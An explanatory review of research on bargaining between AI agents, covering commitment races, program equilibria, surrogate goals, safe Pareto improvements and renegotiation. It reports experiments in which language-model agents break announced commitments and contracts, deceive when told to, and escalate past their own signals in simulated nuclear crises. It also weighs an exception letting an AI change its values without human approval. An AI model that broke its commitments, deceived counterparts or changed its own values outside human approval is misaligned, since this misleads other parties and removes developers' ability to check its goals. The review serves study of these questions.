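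Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn. The difficulty is deciding in advance which actions should depend on what they learn. An agent that adapts to its opponents can avoid fights, but those opponents may exploit it. The right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs about others, and different agents may start with different beliefs. Suppose two updateless agents each think there is a 70% chance that the other will give way in the hawk–dove game. Each expects 55 from fighting and only 35 from being a dove, so both plan to fight and get −50 on average.

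Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. As an AI improves at Go, it can beat humans more easily but not copies of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways both to coordinate and to cheat. Coordination might improve faster, but Soto thinks that assumption needs its own defence. Even so, Soto thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe in practice. Yudkowsky explains how an agent can learn without being harmed by it, but he does not show that two agents with different starting beliefs will choose compatible plans.

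The April 2025 post initially took a more confident view. It deals with superintelligent AIs in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating one another. Its author argues that they are under little time pressure, because each can think as long as it likes if it avoids simulating the others before it commits. The post also proposes punishments that grow with how far the claims conflict. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own claim leaves, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%. By the same rule, two claims of 60% would leave each with 20%.

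The post's author lost much of this confidence within days. On 13 April, they put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately. On 16 April, they described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might choose to give way to any opponent that became rigid without knowing the agent would give way. This would spare the agent some fights without encouraging anyone to become rigid, but rigid opponents would win after all. The author still thinks the graduated punishments could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

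### Transparency and delay

When agents can inspect each other's code, they can make commitments that depend on each other. In the hawk–dove game, an agent could submit a program that plays dove against an identical program and hawk against any other. Against this program, a copy gets 50, an unconditional hawk gets −50, and an unconditional dove gets nothing. No opponent can do better than submit a copy, so both play dove and share the prize. Such a stable pair is called a program equilibrium. But similar programs could also support a 60–40 split, so the agents still have to agree on which one to use.

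Transparency also makes hawkish values worth adopting. If opponents could never see an agent's values, the rate of fighting would stay at the original 25%. If they saw every change instantly, the first agent to change would take the prize without a fight. The rate reaches 40% when agents can see each other's values only after a delay. Faster verification would reduce the number of fights, but it would also reward whoever changed first.

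*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) builds this delay into a general model. Before a time *T*, two agents can commit to constraints on how they will bargain, open or close channels through which they learn about each other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. *T* is when each knows which program the other has committed to. They then bargain according to those programs and either agree or lock in incompatible demands. A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

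An agent may choose not to look at what another agent has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove its commitment to one. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping to influence Alice's choice. Alice can show Bob that this tactic will not work by refusing to look at the demand. DiGiovanni warns that Bob might also refuse to look, and then neither would foresee a clash.

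The model does not assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. Without equilibrium, agents can misjudge each other more often. In the ordinary hawk–dove game, agents fight in a quarter of meetings at the mixed equilibrium, but two agents that each wrongly expect the other to give way will always fight. DiGiovanni considers dropping the equilibrium assumption one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining, but leaves the consequences for later work. The model does assume that every commitment is fully credible, that agents have no private information, and that only two agents interact at a time. It therefore leaves out reputation, which might restrain hawks.

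### Language models with ways to commit

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave language-model agents several weaker ways to commit. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had models play each game for ten rounds, announcing what they would do but remaining free to do otherwise. A Llama model playing against copies of itself broke 98% of its announcements in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but only 10% in one about a common resource. A model's record in one game was therefore a poor guide to whether it would keep its announcements in another. Behavior also changed within a game. A GPT model broke 97% of its announcements in the first round of a public-goods game and 5% in the last.

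*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in simulated nuclear crises, where they signalled their intentions before acting. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at the highest levels. An opponent that learned early in a crisis to trust Claude's signals would have underestimated it later.

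Written contracts have not solved the problem either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated agreements and then broke them when it suited them. Instructions not to break contracts and the prospect of repeated dealings both made this less common, but often substantially reduced the agents' earnings. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested contracts ranging from formal to ordinary language and found that agents did poorly when their positions were unequal. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined hold-up, where one side invests first and the other then demands better terms. A renegotiable option contract had increased investment in an experiment with people, but it did not protect investment between two AI agents.

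In the experiment closest to the theory, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*) had models write programs that could read each other's code. They first tested whether models understood such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

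Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs for ten successive matches, and could study the opponent's previous program before writing the next. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents told only to maximize their score took over in a game about collecting coins. Because agents could rewrite their programs after every match, a bad commitment never lasted longer than ten rounds.

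## Changing values to make conflict less harmful

An agent that can change its values to win concessions can also change them so that a failed negotiation does less damage.

### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now get money from her by threatening to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, the sphere is harmless and she stays alive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post introduced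 the name "surrogate goals".

Clifton, in an agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, adds that the new goal should take slightly fewer resources to threaten than the old one, so that a rational threatener prefers it. Suppose a target gives in to 90% of threats, losing 30 each time. When it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 100 and the threatener 2. The target's expected loss is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37. If the threatener gains whatever the target gives up, its expected gain is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 2 = 26.8.

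Now suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal and gives in as often as before. The threatener loses 1.9 if it attacks that goal. It averages 26.81 by threatening the surrogate goal, so it switches to that threat. The target still loses an average of 27 through concessions, but by its original values it loses nothing when it refuses, so its expected loss falls from 37 to 27.

The target has to take the new threats as seriously as the old ones. If it gave in to only 80% of them because it knew they were harmless, the threatener would average 23.62 and go back to threatening the original goal.

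A target might do better still by refusing all threats, if that deterred them. Baumann worries that threateners would lose from such a policy and so have a reason to punish anyone who adopts it, and that the punishment would fall on the target's original goals. Threateners lose nothing when a target adopts a surrogate goal. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying any tougher defence, so that punishment for that defence, like the threats themselves, falls on the surrogate goal.

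The choice of surrogate goal also matters. Alice can ignore platinum spheres of that size in ordinary life because they almost never occur. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate goal because a death threat would target both it and the original goal. Baumann thinks it may be safer for Alice to dislike larger spheres more, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a bigger sphere instead of threatening her life. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but have chosen surrogate goals of their own, a threat to her life puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere only puts pressure on her. Bob may then prefer the death threat.

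### Private costs and credibility

In the example, the threatener prefers the surrogate threat by only 0.01. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) points out that a threatener may know things about its own costs that the target doesn't. If platinum is scarce and the sphere would cost this threatener 3, it would average 26.7 from the surrogate threat and go back to the original one. The target could guard against this by giving in to 91% of surrogate threats. The threatener would then average 27.03, and the target would lose 27.3, still far below 37. But as the target covers more uncertainty, it has to concede more, which makes threatening it more attractive. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this problem quantitatively, with a threatener that privately knows how much carrying out each threat would hurt it, for example by damaging its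 reputation.

Making the new goal credible is harder, because people often learn what an agent values by watching what it does, and an agent with a well-chosen surrogate goal does almost nothing about it. The agent could spend resources on preventing spheres to prove that it cares, but its original goals need those resources. Once Alice has the new goal, she also has a reason to hide it, because publicizing it invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change beforehand. If Bob thinks the change is a trick, he threatens her life, as he would have done anyway, so she is no worse off.

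An AI system might avoid some of this if developers gave it the surrogate goal from the start and made its goals visible to others. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove one fact without revealing others. The target could prove that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. Verifying an AI's values is still difficult, but here the threatener has some reason to cooperate with the verification, unlike the victim of an ordinary threat.

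### Surrogate goals on top of surrogate goals

Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has the same reason to protect that goal as she had to protect her life. She could add a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, then a third. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda warns that her losses could grow because each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last. Suppose the target has to give in one percentage point more often with each added goal. After ten additions, it gives in to every threat and loses 30 per threat instead of 27. That is still better than losing 37, but a target that always gives in will probably attract more threats and larger demands.

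Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers and rejects a similar device, in which an AI is told that the worst possible event is someone writing a certain string on a piece of paper. Yudkowsky objects that the AI would realize nobody would write the string unless its utility function singled it out, so it would build a successor without that goal. This objection to using surrogate goals against extortion seems weaker than the one about stacking, because an AI that dropped its surrogate goal would again face threats against its original goal.

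Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its modified utility function, so that it would not want to change it again. This would stop the stacking, but it is a form of lock-in. Baumann acknowledges that simply making further changes impossible could be a mistake if the agent later had another good reason to make one. An updateless agent would not need new values, so it would have no new goal to protect. It could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres as if they were serious.

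### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to a harmless "surrogate" threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

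The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and tell the model to adopt one. Another was to train the model further on examples of the desired responses (fine-tuning). A third split the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

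Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to instruct them not to give in to the pointless ones. The models' concessions therefore did not reliably depend on what they stood to lose, which makes it harder to say what their original goals were. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment tested only how the target behaves, since no other agent had to believe that the target held the surrogate goal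 or choose which goal to threaten.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe* Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. They had in mind people who delegate a decision and can't assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. The lottery that replaces a war is an example, as long as both countries agree on the odds. The countries don't have to predict whether their delegates would have fought, because the lottery is better for both countries if the delegates would have fought and changes nothing otherwise.

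Surrogate goals nearly meet this definition. Suppose the target in the earlier example gives in with probability *c*. Moving the threats to the surrogate goal saves the target 100(1 − *c*) and the threatener 0.1(1 − *c*). Neither amount is ever negative, so neither side loses, however likely the target is to give in. The two sides also don't need to agree on what demand would be fair.

A target can do this with little change to its values, or perhaps none. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more general policy, in which the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. The three-step method is a way to produce such a policy in a language model.

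### Renegotiation

Surrogate goals deal with threats, but many conflicts arise because two sides make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem using program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. The hawk–dove program that shares only with copies of itself is an example of such a program.

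The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. Agent A's program demands a 50% share of those values. Agent B's program demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

Now each agent wraps its program in a renegotiation program, which first checks whether the other agent is also using one. If not, it runs the original program. If so, it works out whether the two original programs would end in conflict, and if they would, it proposes an outcome that is better for both agents. Here, both agents propose that they each attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. The proposals match, so the agents carry them out. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they still fight, but less destructively.

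A renegotiation program limits the risk that an agent will weaken its position by agreeing to renegotiate. It acts exactly like the original program against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate. Against one that does, it changes the outcome only when bargaining has failed and both programs propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will therefore prefer some renegotiation program to its original, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate and it chooses renegotiation when the expected payoffs are equal.

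The two sides may still disagree about which improvement to use. If B had proposed a 60–40 settlement while A proposed a takeover attempt, the proposals would not have matched and the device would have gone off. Oesterheld and Conitzer identified this problem, and DiGiovanni and colleagues later partly solved it by letting each player submit a set of acceptable fallbacks. A fixed rule then picks an outcome from the overlap that neither player could improve on without hurting the other.

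The sets will overlap if each player includes fallbacks that give its opponent no more than the opponent would get by giving in completely. As Macé and colleagues explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, these fallbacks never leave the player who includes them worse off. They also give the opponent little reason to bargain harder, because a failed demand gets it no more than giving in completely would.

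Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. A morning slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, and an afternoon slot is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. An evening slot is worth 1 to each, and both get 0 if they don't meet. If each assistant insists on its user's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, they don't schedule a meeting. With renegotiation, they fall back on the evening slot, and each user gets 1, the same as if their own assistant had yielded.

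DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players can always secure at least this much. They also prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general, because players with certain beliefs will never do better. Morning or afternoon would have been worth 4 in total and the evening is worth only 2, so renegotiation can prevent a catastrophe and still lose half the available value.

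### Careful commitments

Clifton earlier proposed "careful commitments" in an agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation. An agent commits to fight only if the other side rejects a particular split, rather than committing to fight unless it gets the whole prize. In the hawk–dove game, both agents would prefer any split that gives each more than 25, their average payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

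There are many such splits, and both agents have to choose the same one. Clifton suggests that they use a standard bargaining solution, but this works only if both use the same one. Alice and Bob clashed over computing power because they used different solutions. Clifton calls the proposal brittle for this reason, and because slightly different estimates of each other's payoffs could make it fail. Committing to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, might be more robust.

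Careful commitments prevent conflict if they succeed. Renegotiation may only make conflict less destructive, but it can help agents that will never agree on a fair split.

### Higher demands once conflict is cheaper

Just as people with insurance may take more risks, agents that expect conflict to be less harmful may make higher demands. Suppose a safe Pareto improvement reduces the harm from losing a fight in the hawk–dove game from 200 to 120. If agents play hawk as often as before, their average payoff rises from 25 to 35. But agents now have more reason to play hawk. In the new equilibrium, the share of hawks rises from half to five sixths, 69% of meetings end in fights, and the average payoff falls to about 8, leaving everyone worse off than when fights were more destructive.

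An agent will want to know that agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement won't lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could reassure it. One is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part. Renegotiation programs meet this condition when the agents choose them independently of each other, because the original demands stay fixed.

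Foreknowledge independence is stricter. The agent must make the same demands it would have made if it had *known in advance* that its counterpart would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had not expected conflict to be less harmful. That agent meets the first condition but not the second. The center has not settled which condition is necessary. The hawk–dove numbers support the stricter one, because the increase in hawks comes from what agents expect before they meet anyone.

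The order in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal and sets its demands may be crucial. If it adopts the goal first, it will care about the threats its later demands might provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, expecting to adopt a surrogate goal later, it can demand more because the threats it risks would be aimed at a goal it doesn't yet care about.

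### What the proofs assume

The results about renegotiation assume that the agents commit at the same time, can read each other's programs perfectly, and know each other's payoffs. An agent that commits first might influence what the other commits to, as in a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that in unpublished work the main argument did not seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but the Center still plans to check this.

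The assumption about punishment is also open to doubt. It is reasonable if agents study each other's programs in detail, because a renegotiation program acts just like the original against anyone who doesn't renegotiate. But an agent that fears manipulation might check only whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against everyone who does. The center also found a flaw in one of the 2024 algorithms. It offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent risks little by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the center has not yet confirmed it formally.

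Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification. Even if a modified strategy beats the original, an agent shouldn't necessarily use it, since a third strategy might be better than both. The surrogate goal in the earlier example reduced the target's expected loss from 37 to 27, but that comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the target could reliably deter every threat by refusing to give in, and so lose nothing.

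One reply is to split the decision in two. The agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then chooses its other commitments, including whether to refuse threats, so it has the protection whatever it chooses. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer another reply. They don't restrict which programs the players might start with, so a player who finds a better third strategy can add renegotiation to that one too. Both replies seem right, but the first depends on the agent not having made its demands already, and the second depends on the beliefs about punishment.

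### The 2026 agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't fully confident, because AIs or people might make crude commitments early on that rule these improvements out. In April 2026, it set out plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, including when a user asks for them, and whether they fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable. Other tests would check whether models understand the concept, make serious mistakes when reasoning about it, or treat disputed questions as settled. The center planned to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to simulated worlds such as Welfare Diplomacy.

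The agenda links to one preliminary example but gives no scores. In the researchers' experience, current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The center also worries that training models to avoid bad commitments could make them too slow to make good ones.

### Should developers ban AIs from changing their values?

The agenda also warns against strictly prohibiting an AI from changing its values without human approval, though developers might have good reasons for such a rule. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could not adopt one to limit the harm from later threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and expects it to add very little risk.

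The case for the ban is strong. An AI that can rewrite its goals may no longer have the values its developers tested. Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximizer lost its original goal entirely through changes that each looked sensible at the time. A ban that covers everyone would also help in the hawk–dove game, because both agents did worse once both could change their values.

The exception also relies on the AI's own judgement when humans may be unable to check it. The AI would have to decide that humans were really out of reach and that the change was really a surrogate goal, and an AI with bad values could be wrong or dishonest about both.

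Developers could get much of the benefit without the exception. They could install a surrogate goal before deploying the AI, as Baumann suggests, or approve one in advance. They could also have the AI treat surrogate threats like real ones without changing its values, as the three-step method does. The exception would matter mainly if an AI faced a kind of threat that nobody had prepared for and could not reach anyone in time. Otherwise, a ban that allows changes humans approve seems compatible with surrogate goals, if the people giving approval know what surrogate goals are and consider them early enough.
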